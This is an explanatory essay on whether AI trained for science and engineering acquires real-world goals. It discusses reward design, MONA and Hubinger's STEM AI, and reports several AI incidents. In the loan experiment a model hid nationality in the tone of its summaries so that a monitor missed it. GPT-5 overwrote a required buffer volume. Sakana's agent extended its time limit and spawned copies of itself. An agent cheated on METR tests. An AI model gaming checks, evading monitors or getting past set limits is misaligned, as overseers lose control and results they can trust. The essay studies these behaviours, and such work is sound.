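A diagram is reliable only if its arrows are correct. Developers might, for example, leave out the path by which a badly formed proof crashes the checker in a way that counts as a pass. Everitt and colleagues also point out that diagrams don't show the relative strength of incentives, which can matter a great deal.

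### A plain report and a persuasive one

Suppose an AI can write either of two reports on a new engine. The plain report describes a design that has an 80% chance of working if built, and there is a 50% chance that engineers who read it will build the engine. The persuasive report describes a design that has only a 70% chance of working, but there is a 90% chance that engineers will build it.

| What developers score | Plain report | Persuasive report |
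|---|---|---|
| Whether the design works in an accurate simulator | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Whether a working engine gets built | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |

The plain report scores higher in training with the simulator, but the persuasive one scores higher in training on working engines, and would do so even if its design worked only 45 per cent of the time. Training on engines can make an AI's reports more persuasive even if the AI doesn't intend to persuade anyone, because training strengthens whatever kind of writing tends to precede high scores.

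Counting working engines is a reasonable way to score engineering, since people want working engines, but it ignores the engines that fail. The plain report leads to a failed engine with probability 0.10, and the persuasive one with probability 0.27. If a failure does more than about 1.35 times as much harm as a success does good, people would be better off with the plain report.

Developers could also keep the real tests and remove the reward for persuasion. If they drew lots to decide which engines to build, the report would not influence the decision, and the expected scores of the engines built would be 0.8 and 0.7 again. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a more general method, in which developers pick out the parts of the world that a system should not use as a means and stop the reward from depending on them. Drawing lots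 is practical for small samples of alloy, but nobody would use it to choose which rockets to build.

### Whether people can score science without its effects

Barnett doubted this because readers judge research by how a result fits into the rest of the project, whether it helps with their own plans, and whether the writing is convincing. To do well by this standard, an AI has to take account of people and their purposes. Barnett claimed only that earning the score required thinking about the real world, not that the AI would end up pursuing the score itself.

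simon's answer, that the criteria need not depend on what an output later causes, seems right about much of what a referee does. A referee can check whether a derivation is valid, or whether the data support the conclusion, without asking who will use the result. However, the grade still depends on what the referee comes to believe. Such criteria remove the reward for getting an engine built, but an AI could still gain by misleading the referee.

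In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) argue that developers optimise AI for whatever proxy for scientific value is available. Some optimise for acceptance at conferences. Google DeepMind's GNoME searched for theoretically stable crystals and proposed 2.2 million, but materials scientists described the results as mostly impossible to make and of little use.

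Thais and colleagues propose assessing AI by five norms instead. A result should be traceable to its evidence, verifiable, and intelligible to scientists. It should also fit existing knowledge or come with an acknowledgment of the conflict, and its uncertainty should be stated honestly. They suggest scoring each step of the reasoning during training, because a correct prediction reached through a false correlation is not scientific knowledge. This scoring needs experts, since no program can yet reliably check whether a causal inference is sound or a stated uncertainty is appropriate.

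Most of these norms suit simon's position, because a referee can apply them to a report and the existing evidence. Intelligibility is an exception, and Thais and colleagues consider it central. They think science aims at understanding, which requires somebody to grasp why things happen as they do. If they are right, part of a result's scientific value is its effect on people, and a score that leaves people out cannot measure that part. They distinguish their concern from the debate about catastrophic risk, but they support Barnett on this point.

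The blogger shash42 is more hopeful, arguing in *Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence* that science would be a better training ground for AI than business or politics, where success often comes from gaining power. Finding a scientific result can take years, but once someone has understood it, other scientists can verify it much more easily. Scientists also have norms of honesty that they enforce fairly well.

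The difficulty is that verification can come long after a paper is written. shash42 admits that signals from experiments can be slow, that judgements of a result's importance are slower and noisy, and that most science needs wet laboratories or human subjects. A reader can grade a paper today, while a failed replication might take two years to come to light. Developers who use the quick grade reward papers that look verified. Waiting for the replication gives them a score that is harder to game, but one that depends on what happens in other people's laboratories. shash42 also hopes that such training would teach AI to plan and carry out long projects, the ability that Gillen and Barnett expect to bring goals with it.

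### The cancer cure and the hypothetical world

Gillen thought simon's proposal failed for the problems people most want to solve. For chess or formal proofs, developers can write down what a solution looks like. For a cancer treatment, they only know how to describe success as patients ending up alive, healthy and not traumatised. Gillen allowed that a good treatment might be definable without mentioning the future, but nobody knows that definition, and he expected it to be complicated.

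This shows that success is defined in terms of future results, but developers can sometimes calculate a score without waiting for them. They could ask an AI to predict the results of finished trials, as they could with last year's alloy. But old trials are a poor guide to a kind of drug that nobody has tried, so developers have to wait for results from patients or trust a forecast from a person or a simulator.

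Scoring an AI with a simulator brings back the case of a planner in a hypothetical world, which Gillen called a loophole. The AI would consider a rocket's consequences only inside that world, and its goals would not concern what happened to real rockets. simon had simulator scoring in mind only for engineering, which he thought was more tied to the real world than most scientific work an AI would do.

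The two reports' scores depend on what the hypothetical world contains. If it contains only metal, fuel and heat, persuasive writing doesn't raise a report's score. If it also contains realistic engineers who decide whether to build, the persuasive report again scores higher, 0.63 to 0.40, and writing that persuades realistic imaginary engineers will probably persuade real ones. This is a concrete reason for simon's warning against including detailed political forecasts. A laboratory that wants a safe simulator should simulate as few people as the problem allows, which is easier for a fuel pump than for a cancer treatment.

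### Whether ignoring the future is simpler

An AI might learn to care about real effects even if its score ignores them, but simon doubted it because he expected training to find the simpler solution, which ignores them too. He gave the example of a network trained only to play chess. Training would tend to remove any part of the network that considered something else, because that part would not be used for chess. Even if the network had spare capacity, such thoughts would earn no reward, and simon saw no other reason for them to develop.

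Gillen asked in what sense this was simpler. One common measure, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that does the task, and another is the amount of computation the task takes. He thought that planning for a hypothetical world and planning for the real one were equally simple by both measures. To design a rocket for either world, a system has to work out how the metal will behave once people have shaped it.

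Gillen compared two worlds in which the rocket might fly, while simon compared solving the design problem alone with solving it and working out how the report would affect the real world. The second task includes the first, so it takes at least as much computing, and simon was right about that comparison.

How much this matters depends on what the system has already learned. A network trained from scratch would have to learn a model of readers, budgets and governments before it could consider its effects on them, and training it on a chess score doesn't reward it for learning one. A language model trained on much of the internet has such a model before anyone teaches it to design engines. Using that model may add very little complexity, so simplicity could be a weak protection in the systems that companies build.

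### Rewarding each step by a supervisor's foresight

A human supervisor can also forecast consequences, and developers can use the forecast as the score. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a training method based on this idea at Google DeepMind, called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). They wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, such as tampering with a sensor now to score more later.

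In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. At step *i* of a task with *T* steps, training favours the action that leads to the highest expected value of

*rᵢ* + *rᵢ*₊₁ + … + *r*_T,

where *r* is the reward at each step. An early action can therefore earn credit for anything it makes possible later. MONA replaces the sum with

*rᵢ* + *aᵢ*,

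where *aᵢ* is the supervisor's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The supervisor can use everything that has happened so far but must not wait to see what the action leads to. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, as long as the supervisor can see why each step is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues used a causal influence diagram to prove that a system trained this way gains nothing at step *i* by influencing later states or rewards, whereas under ordinary reinforcement learning it can gain by influencing all of them.

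The researchers tried MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was scored first on whether the tests were correct, but not on whether they covered enough different cases, and then on how many of its own tests the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then wrote bad programs that passed them. With MONA, it got a lower training score, but its programs did better on tests that the researchers had withheld. This setting resembles research, in which a scientist often helps decide how others will test a claim.

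In another setting, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to describe the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities and used the tone to decide. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

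The remaining setting was a simple game in which a system was meant to push one box into a hole, but could block a camera with a box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) summarised results that the original researchers had released for a neural network.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
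| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with approval from a trained classifier (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row comes from Heath's own experiments, which replaced the exact approval with a program that had learned to estimate it. The hacking did not come back, but the system rarely did the task either. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. A system that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so we can't tell from this row whether learned approval is safe.

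The approval must also be a real forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading each summary, the hidden use of nationality returned. They rank kinds of approval from safer to riskier. Near the safe end, a supervisor predicts whether the action will help. Toward the risky end, the supervisor lets the AI finish the task in an accurate simulator and scores the result. This loses most of the safety benefit, but the AI still gains nothing from features of the real world that the simulator leaves out, which is the protection simon wanted from a hypothetical world.

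In a laboratory, the supervisor could score each proposed experiment before anyone ran it. An AI would then get no reward for a series of defensible choices that together produced a significant but false result. Heath connects this to automated science, arguing that rewarding significant results encourages false discoveries, but rewarding an AI only for following a preregistered plan may leave it unable to discover anything.

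Step-by-step scores must also account for all the evidence so far. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that a score based only on the latest record can overlook earlier evidence that changes the value of an action. If a pressure reading three steps ago showed that an engine's fault was on the fuel side, stripping the coolant pump is a waste of time, whatever the latest reading was. The paper also gives a condition under which step scores lead to the same best actions as a score for the final result. But if the final score rewards persuasion, step scores that meet this condition will also favor persuasion.

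### What foresight costs and what it leaves open

MONA's main drawback is that a system learns only plans whose value the supervisor can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in one game looked like a blunder to top players, who only later saw that it was brilliant. AlphaGo would probably never have learned that move from a supervisor's approval.

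Scientists could lose discoveries in the same way. Suppose a supervisor expects one experiment to yield 0.5 bits of information and another 0.3, but the second would actually yield 0.9. An AI trained on the supervisor's approval will learn to propose the first. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the supervisor has perfect foresight. They also prove that if the approval correctly values each action on the assumption that an expert will finish the task, the system does at least as well as the expert. But they don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think people can still catch and fix most reward hacking.

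The AI could explain to the supervisor why the second experiment is better. Farquhar and colleagues allow this, but warn that it makes another kind of reward hacking more likely, in which a single action earns undeserved approval. MONA doesn't protect against this. A research report graded as a whole is a single step, so an AI trained with MONA could still learn to write persuasive reports if those impressed the grader more.

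Replacing the grader with a program doesn't solve this. Developers often use a *reward model*, a program trained to predict people's preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model learned to get high scores from a reward model through habits such as stacking up questions to a simulated patient. It learned some of the same habits whether training scored one reply or the average of up to four.

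### Why the score does not settle the goal

All these methods change what earns a reward, but the trained system's goal need not be the reward or anything like it. The proof about MONA covers what a system would have an incentive to influence if it chose actions to maximise its score. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that a system won't carry them out. A system might still do so because of a character it acquired earlier in training, for example.

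A mistake in the loan experiment shows how much earlier training can matter. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality, the opposite of what the score alone would suggest, and it kept hiding the information in the tone of its summaries. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so training had few examples of the rewarded behaviour to strengthen.

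Scoring a system only on immediate results can also teach it to look further ahead. Developers first train language models to predict the next word or part of a word, yet the models write coherent paragraphs, because good predictions require some grasp of where a text is going. Similarly, a model that learned from people's writing how to plan a career or win an argument might keep those abilities while learning to design engines for a simulator.

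Suppose one AI aims only to produce designs that pass the simulator, while another aims to get real engines built. If the second AI sacrifices some design quality to be more persuasive, its score drops from 0.8 to 0.7, and training discourages this. If it keeps the better design and describes it persuasively, it still scores 0.8, the same as with a plain report. Training on that score would not discourage the persuasion, even though it would lead real engineers to build the engine more often. Training could also fail to remove persuasion that lowers the score if the AI recognised that it was in training and wrote plainly until later. That would take a much more sophisticated AI, and simon treated a system capable of subverting its own training as the limit of his argument.

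Conversely, an AI that developers reward for working engines might never acquire engines as a goal. It might instead learn to write confidently because confident reports tended to be rewarded. An AI with either the goal or the habit would behave the same way until circumstances changed. If engineers became suspicious of confident reports, an AI whose goal was to get engines built would start to sound modest, while one with only the habit would keep writing confidently even as engineers stopped building its designs.

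## AI systems that run experiments and what their conduct shows

A laboratory is a good place to look for goals in the behavioural sense because circumstances there change often, as when samples spoil or machines jam. In a *closed-loop laboratory*, software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Researchers have built several of these laboratories in recent years, and in some of them the software has done things nobody asked for.

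### One cycle in a yeast laboratory

The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a closed-loop laboratory that a team at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built to study brewer's yeast. The team began with about 60,000 recorded relationships between the yeast's traits, physiology and metabolism. A program searched these for patterns and wrote them as explicit logical rules, producing 735 small logic programs. Combining the programs with measurements of the molecules inside yeast cells gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers then picked hypotheses about five of these amino acids: glutamate, arginine, proline, glutamine and lysine.

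A language model was used only at this stage, to help design experiments that the laboratory could do and to translate them into instructions for the machines. Robots moved the liquids, grew the yeast under chemical stress and took samples, while instruments tracked growth and measured the cells' molecules at the end.

Some of the predictions failed. Arginine did not protect yeast from lithium, although it did make caffeine more harmful than their separate effects would suggest. In the most interesting failure, the system had proposed that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid, but the results did not fit the mechanism it had predicted. The researchers fed the new measurements back in, and a regression model ranked other molecules that might better explain resistance. This led the system to form and test a new hypothesis about aminoadipate, a molecule involved in processing lysine.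 Growth in formic acid improved by about 7 per cent for each extra millimole of aminoadipate per litre, an effect the researchers believe nobody had shown before.

The laboratory also kept a searchable record of its results, including negative ones. When the system later proposed that proline might protect against formic acid, the record already contained the relevant measurements from an earlier experiment that had used proline as a control. These measurements contradicted the idea, so the system gave a new test low priority.

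The laboratory as a whole therefore kept looking for an explanation after its first one failed. But people were involved at many of the points where persistence mattered. They chose which hypotheses to pursue, returned the data to the software, carried sample plates between workstations and replaced supplies.

### Finding things out and finding the best recipe

Ross King, the senior researcher on the yeast project, had worked on automated laboratories for more than twenty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces today's systems back to two of his earlier machines, Adam and Eve. Adam studied yeast genes. It kept rival hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would tell them apart, and revised the probability of each. Its method of choosing experiments was similar to maximising expected information gain. Eve screened chemical compounds and put more emphasis on finding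 good ones efficiently.

PoLARIS, a laboratory built by researchers at North Carolina State University and Brown University, is more like Eve. It makes nanoplatelets, crystal sheets a few billionths of a metre thick that absorb and give off light. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* reports that PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours to make lead-free nanoplatelets brighter. The ingredients for each recipe react inside a tiny moving droplet, an instrument measures the light, and an algorithm adjusts the next recipe. According to 中評社's *AI實驗室12小時鑒定出無鉛納米材料*, there were billions of possible recipes. At an average of six minutes each, trying even one billion would take more than 11,000 years, so the algorithm has to predict which recipes are worth trying.

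An optimiser therefore also has to learn, and from outside it can look like a system that pursues knowledge. Suppose recipe A has a known brightness of 80, while recipe B is equally likely to have a brightness of 60 or 90. Testing B yields 1 bit of information. A system whose only goal is brightness will still test B if it can go back to A afterwards, because the brighter of the two will have an average brightness of 85. If B were instead equally likely to be 60 or 70, testing it would again yield 1 bit, but the optimiser would not test it, since A is brighter either way. A system like Adam might test B in both cases.

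### GPT-5 and the cost of a protein

PoLARIS searches with a purpose-built algorithm. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks instead had GPT-5, a general language model, choose the experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) presents this as a step beyond mathematics and physics, where people can often evaluate an idea without touching the physical world.

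In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues asked GPT-5 to reduce the cost per gram of making a protein outside living cells. The reactions used the contents of broken-open bacteria, DNA and a mixture of other chemicals. The protein glows green, so instruments could measure the yield from its light. GPT-5 designed the recipes, 78 to a plastic plate, with four copies of each. A program checked that each design was valid, Ginkgo's machines mixed and measured the reactions, and the results went back to GPT-5. Over six rounds in six months, it tested 29,527 recipes.

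The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best previously published one. Higher yield (3.04 grams of protein per litre instead of 2.39) and cheaper ingredients (about $1,280 per litre instead of $1,676) contributed about equally to the saving. Michael Jewett, the Stanford bioengineer whose laboratory had set the earlier record, told Scientific American that the result was a pretty big deal.

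It is hard to say how much GPT-5 contributed to this. Staff at Ginkgo wrote all the instructions for the machines and prepared and loaded the chemicals. GPT-5 noted that copies of the same recipe gave inconsistent results, and staff then changed several stock solutions to make them easier to dispense accurately. It also suggested new ingredients, and staff bought the ones they could find. Just before the fourth round, when performance jumped, the team improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, gave GPT-5 a computer and internet access, and showed it the paper describing the earlier record, but nobody ran that round without these changes for comparison.

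The results GPT-5 received also didn't quite measure what the team wanted. They came mainly from very small wells, while the comparison with the earlier record used larger tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. Of the six finalists, the one that was cheapest in the tubes made the least protein in the small wells. Staff ran the tube tests by hand.

Retesting matters in any search this large because a system can choose a recipe because of a lucky reading without doing anything improper. Copies of a recipe on the same plate typically varied by 17 per cent, so the average of four copies would vary by about 8.5 per cent. If all 29,527 recipes had been equally good, the luckiest would still have looked about a third better than the average.

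In the first three rounds, another language model, told to act as a principal investigator, graded each proposed design before the team ran it. The best recipes came from high-graded and low-graded designs alike, and results also improved in two later, ungraded rounds. The team did not establish whether the grades helped. This matters for Farquhar and colleagues' proposal to reward each step based on a supervisor's forecast, which works only if the supervisor can tell which experiments are promising.

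### A laboratory that writes its own steps

GPT-5 chose what to mix but not how the machines should mix it. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, leaves much more of the second task to software. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe six language-model agents with different jobs, such as reading the literature, checking which chemicals are in stock, and writing code for the instruments. The software gives the agents a plain-language list of what each instrument can do, such as set a temperature. A user only has to say what the experiment should achieve.

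In one test, the user asked for a way to build DNA strands with the highest possible yield and, as a second priority, in the shortest time. The agents chose between two washing solutions, added a detergent, and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and several other ingredients. The share of strands that grew correctly at each step rose from 93 to 98 per cent. After 100 steps, about 13 per cent of strands would be complete at the higher rate, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 at the lower one. The agents then tried a shorter reaction and stopped after the yield slipped to 97.8 per cent.

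Stopping was right because the user had put yield first, though the drop was small enough that it could have been chance. It is also slight evidence against the idea that an agent that overcomes obstacles will keep pushing for more. But the agents stopped because the request implied they should, so the episode doesn't show what they would have done if a person had told them to stop before they reached their target.

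AutoDNA also did useful things that were not in its instructions. In a test for genetic sequences, the code-writing agent added a command to close the tubes before heating them, apparently to keep the liquid from evaporating. It also detected that its own program had left out a transfer of liquid, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. When two experiments needed the same heater, the agents could rewrite one to use a different machine. Gillen and Barnett expect research to require this kind of improvisation. Each of these actions helped the experiment and harmed nobody, but a rule against all unrequested actions would have stopped the agent from closing the tubes.

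Their largest demonstration stored digital data in DNA and read it back. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, reports that the version published in *Nature* in November 2026 used 11,382 machine operations and recovered the data without error, while people restocked chemicals and maintained the machines. The number of operations doesn't measure how many obstacles the agents overcame. A fixed script would complete all of them 89 per cent of the time if each operation had a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and 32 per cent of the time if the chance were 1 in 10,000. To judge the agents' persistence, one would need to know what went wrong and what they did about it.

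*Self-Building Labs* (2026) shows one way to give software this freedom while keeping some control. Its agent wrote a program of 236 commands for making quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. A person had to approve the plan first. The agent tested the program in a simulator and then recorded its *hash*, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The agent could choose its method in advance, but people could detect any change made after the review.

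### The A-Lab's new materials

An earlier laboratory shows that a loop can succeed by its own standard and still not do what people wanted. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that their A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The software took its targets from a list of predicted crystals, proposed ways to make them from powders, and had robots heat the powders. It then compared the product's X-ray pattern with the expected one, and tried another method if the target made up too little of the sample.

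Josh Leeman and other outside chemists examined the published patterns and concluded in a 2024 paper that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. One problem was disorder. The predicted crystals had each metal in its own regular place, but in many real crystals two metals share the same places at random. They thought that many of the products were known disordered materials that the automated analysis had misidentified as the ordered targets. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab paper later received a correction.

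If the critics were right, the A-Lab's goal, in the behavioural sense, was a good enough match between two X-ray patterns. Pursuing that match would have looked the same as making new materials if the predictions and the analysis had been sound. There is no sign that the software deceived anyone. People had chosen the wrong test for success, and the laboratory worked fast enough to produce dozens of doubtful results in under three weeks.

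### How far these goals reach

The laboratories differ in how much the software could change in order to get a result.

| Laboratory | Aim, chosen by people | What the software could change | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Explain how yeast responds to stress | Hypotheses, compounds, doses | Set the scope, moved plates, replaced supplies |
| PoLARIS | The brightest lead-free nanoplatelets | Amounts, temperature, reaction time | Chose the starting materials and the limits |
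| OpenAI and Ginkgo | The lowest cost per gram of protein | Recipes, within set volumes | Wrote machine instructions, prepared chemicals, improved the DNA and extract |
| AutoDNA | Whatever a user requests | Chemicals, steps, code, choice of instrument | Restocked chemicals, maintained machines |
| A-Lab | New materials from a list of predictions | Powders and heating | Chose the targets, interpreted the results |

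PoLARIS acts on the physical world, and its score depends on the results. It also keeps producing brighter crystals from many different starting recipes, so it has a real-world goal in the behavioural sense, yet hardly anyone would worry about it. If the lamp that lights the crystals began to fade, every recipe would look dimmer, and PoLARIS could respond only by changing amounts, temperatures and times. It would not order a new lamp or resist being shut down.

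This suggests that simon conceded too much by accepting that an AI that does experiments must be dangerous because it does real-world tasks. A fully automated scientist might be dangerous, but the danger would depend on the range of obstacles it could deal with and whether those included people's decisions. A wider range also makes a laboratory more useful, which is why AutoDNA's builders wanted their agents to construct their own search space instead of keeping to one that people had defined.

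Ilke Arslan, who helps lead the work on automated laboratories at Argonne National Laboratory, told the website AZoM that people usually specify which property the system should optimise, and it starts again with different solutions if it falls short. Before staff at Argonne let machines handle real chemicals, they rehearse the commands with water or other harmless liquids. Rehearsal is a sensible way to find mistakes in a fixed routine, but it can't cover every step an agent might later add.

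None of these systems chose its own research problem. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) consider this a lasting weakness of current designs. In the successes they review, people specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success. They argue that published papers leave out much of what a laboratory scientist needs to know, such as which methods fail. They also cite an experiment in which language models in simulated research extended known results but failed to notice when they should abandon a hypothesis. At Chalmers, much of the progress from the failed glutamate hypothesis to aminoadipate came from a regression model and a team of people, not the language model.

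This weakness has two implications for safety. A system that clings to a false hypothesis is a poor scientist, however persistent it is. But the fact that laboratories have not chosen their own aims is weak evidence that they never would, because they had no opportunity to do so. Bisht and colleagues also cite a finding that the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in an agent's success, while the program around it accounted for only 1.5 per cent. If this holds generally, deleting the program that contains the goal would leave most of the ability intact, and another program could direct it towards a different goal.

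### The buffer that GPT-5 tried to change

One incident in the protein laboratory comes closer to the behaviour that Gillen and Barnett fear. Every reaction had to contain 2 microlitres of a basic buffer solution and have a total volume of 20 microlitres. In one plate design, GPT-5 tried to overwrite the required volume of buffer, which made room in the design for more of the other ingredients. The checking program accepted the design, and the machines mixed reactions larger than 20 microlitres. The team then changed the checking program so that this could not happen again.

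This could be an optimiser getting around a constraint to make protein more cheaply, or it could be confusion about volumes. Smith and colleagues discuss it as a hallucination, a language model's confident mistake, alongside a plate on which GPT-5 had converted units wrongly and every well contained only sugar. The unit error didn't serve the objective, since those wells produced no protein.

The two plates were less than 1 per cent of the 480 that the laboratory ran, but that count excludes designs that the check caught breaking a rule. The team asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the check. The repair closed one way around the rule, and the team reported no attempt at another, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 would have kept looking for one.

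### Agents that do research on computers

In computational research, the experiment is a program, and the limits on it are often programs too. An agent that can edit code may be able to edit its clock, its records or the test that decides whether it has succeeded. It also doesn't have to wait for a person to move samples around a lab. Xie, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are AI Scientists from Changing the World?*, found that most progress in automating whole experiments had been in computer science, although agents still struggled to design and validate rigorous experiments.

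The best-known early incident involved the AI Scientist, an agent that the Japanese company Sakana AI released in 2024. It proposed ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments and wrote papers about them. Its developers, Chris Lu and colleagues, gave each experiment a time limit. When some experiments took too long, the agent tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote a program that kept starting new copies of itself until somebody intervened. In a third, it saved its work so often that it filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

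Extending the time limit helped the agent finish, so it fits the pattern of a system getting past an obstacle that people had set. The other two incidents fit much less well, because endless copies and a full disk are more likely to stop an experiment than to complete it. Someone who heard only about the time limit would probably find the agent more sinister than someone who heard about all three incidents. Lu and colleagues recommended running such agents in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment from which a program can't affect other systems.

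Far more capable agents have since behaved this way too, so the clumsiness of early ones can't fully explain it. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its tests, and that it did not consider its time estimates for the model robust. The cheating shows that the model can find ways to score that the testers did not intend, but not that it would behave this way in work that nobody scores, where there may be no such shortcut. In August 2026 METR concluded that the agents in an incident at the company Hugging Face had seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation was scored.

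An agent's result can fall short even when the agent doesn't cheat. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two case studies in which agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on questions from research papers that had not yet been published, so they could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome.

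This is evidence that an agent can be good at getting past technical obstacles and still not produce research that experts accept. Gillen and Barnett's argument is mostly about the ability to get past obstacles. Agents may become persistent before they become good scientists, which would be a problem for safety. But two papers are a very small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been hard to please. The study also provides little evidence about whether the agents had goals beyond the task.

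### Four explanations

An agent that exceeds the limits of its task may have a *persistent goal*, such as finishing the experiment, and treat the limits as obstacles. The task may also have been *badly specified*, so that it was unclear that the limit was a rule. A *faulty set-up* may have left no honest way to succeed, or failed to enforce a limit people thought was in force. Or the agent may be *imitating* its training data. Programmers often extend a time limit when a program runs out of time, and a model trained on much of their code could do the same.

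A single incident is rarely enough to show which explanation is right, because all four can account for the same edit. They make different predictions about what happens when people change the situation.

| Explanation | People state the limit as a clear rule | People make the task possible within the limit | People block the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | May break the rule if this helps | Takes whichever route is easier | Looks for another shortcut |
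| Badly specified task | Keeps to the rule | May still take the shortcut | Looks for a permitted solution |
| Faulty set-up | May still have no honest way to succeed | Does the task properly | Fails |
| Imitation | Depends on what usually follows such a rule in its training data | May repeat the habit anyway | Repeats familiar moves, even useless ones |

Suppose an agent with a persistent goal would extend the time limit in 90 per cent of such cases, and an agent that had merely misunderstood would do so in 60 per cent. Seeing one extension multiplies the odds of a persistent goal over a misunderstanding by only 1.5. Now suppose someone has plainly told the agent not to change the limit, and that the first agent would still extend it 50 per cent of the time and the second only 5 per cent. One extension would then multiply the odds by 10. These figures are invented, but they show why one incident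 after a clear instruction is as strong evidence of a persistent goal as several incidents without one.

By this standard, the time-limit case is weak evidence of a persistent goal. The agent's job was to edit code, and extending a limit is an ordinary edit, so imitation and poor specification are enough to explain it. The buffer incident is stronger evidence in one respect, because the required volume was explicit. But it happened once in 480 plates, and a gap in the checking program explains why the design reached the machines, though not why GPT-5 proposed it.

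GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is harder to dismiss as an accident, and training that rewards agents for passing tests is an obvious possible cause. Such training could teach an agent to exploit a flawed test whenever it happens to notice one, which is a nuisance in research because it produces false results. It could also teach an agent to seek control over its tests and to keep seeking it when people close one route after another, which would be a goal in the sense that Gillen and Barnett worry about. To tell which habit an agent has learned, testers would have to run it many times with different rules and obstacles, including an order to stop. They would also have to count the runs in which nothing happened, because people mostly write about the striking incidents.

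## Assistants trained only on mathematics or theory

Such tests would matter less for an AI that had never learned about clocks, budgets or off switches. It couldn't plan around a time limit without knowing that it was running on a computer, or try to persuade readers without knowing that they existed. Some researchers have therefore proposed making a research AI safe by limiting what it learns. Such a *domain-limited system* would represent and optimise only things inside a closed subject, such as chess positions or formal proofs.

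### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called one version of this idea STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these subjects and use *transparency tools*, methods for inspecting what goes on inside a network, to make sure that the model's reasoning stayed within its sandbox. This sandbox is a limit on subject matter, whereas the one that Lu and colleagues recommended for their agent is a sealed-off computer. The main subject it excludes is people, because a model without a detailed picture of human behaviour would be much worse at tricking anyone.

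Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged every proposal by the same four criteria. One was *outer alignment*, which is whether people would like a model that really tried to achieve what the training rewards. He thought STEM AI would probably fail this criterion, because he expected the best possible solver of STEM problems to have instrumental goals that put it at odds with people.

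*Inner alignment* is the question of whether training would produce a model that tries to achieve the rewarded objective. Hubinger distrusted that objective, so he hoped the sandbox would stop the model from pursuing it to its dangerous limit, but he didn't think the sandbox was enough. A model could stay within engineering and still design a second model that didn't. For example, the best controller for a coolant pump might be a program that keeps learning after it is installed, and it might learn about the operators. Developers would therefore also have to stop the model from running any internal search for ways to reach an objective, or keep that search from looking beyond the immediate answer.

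*Training competitiveness* is whether a leading team could train such a system without losing its lead. Hubinger left this open because it depended on how hard STEM problems would be for machine learning compared with language or robotics. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do what people want advanced AI for. He considered this one of the proposal's biggest problems, though he thought advances in protein folding or nanotechnology alone might be more valuable than anything else an AI could do.

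STEM AI was also the only one of the 11 proposals that could not help make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. It might speed up the development of general AI without making it any safer. Even if a STEM AI were perfectly safe, its developers would still have to worry about general AI built by others.

### Why leave people out

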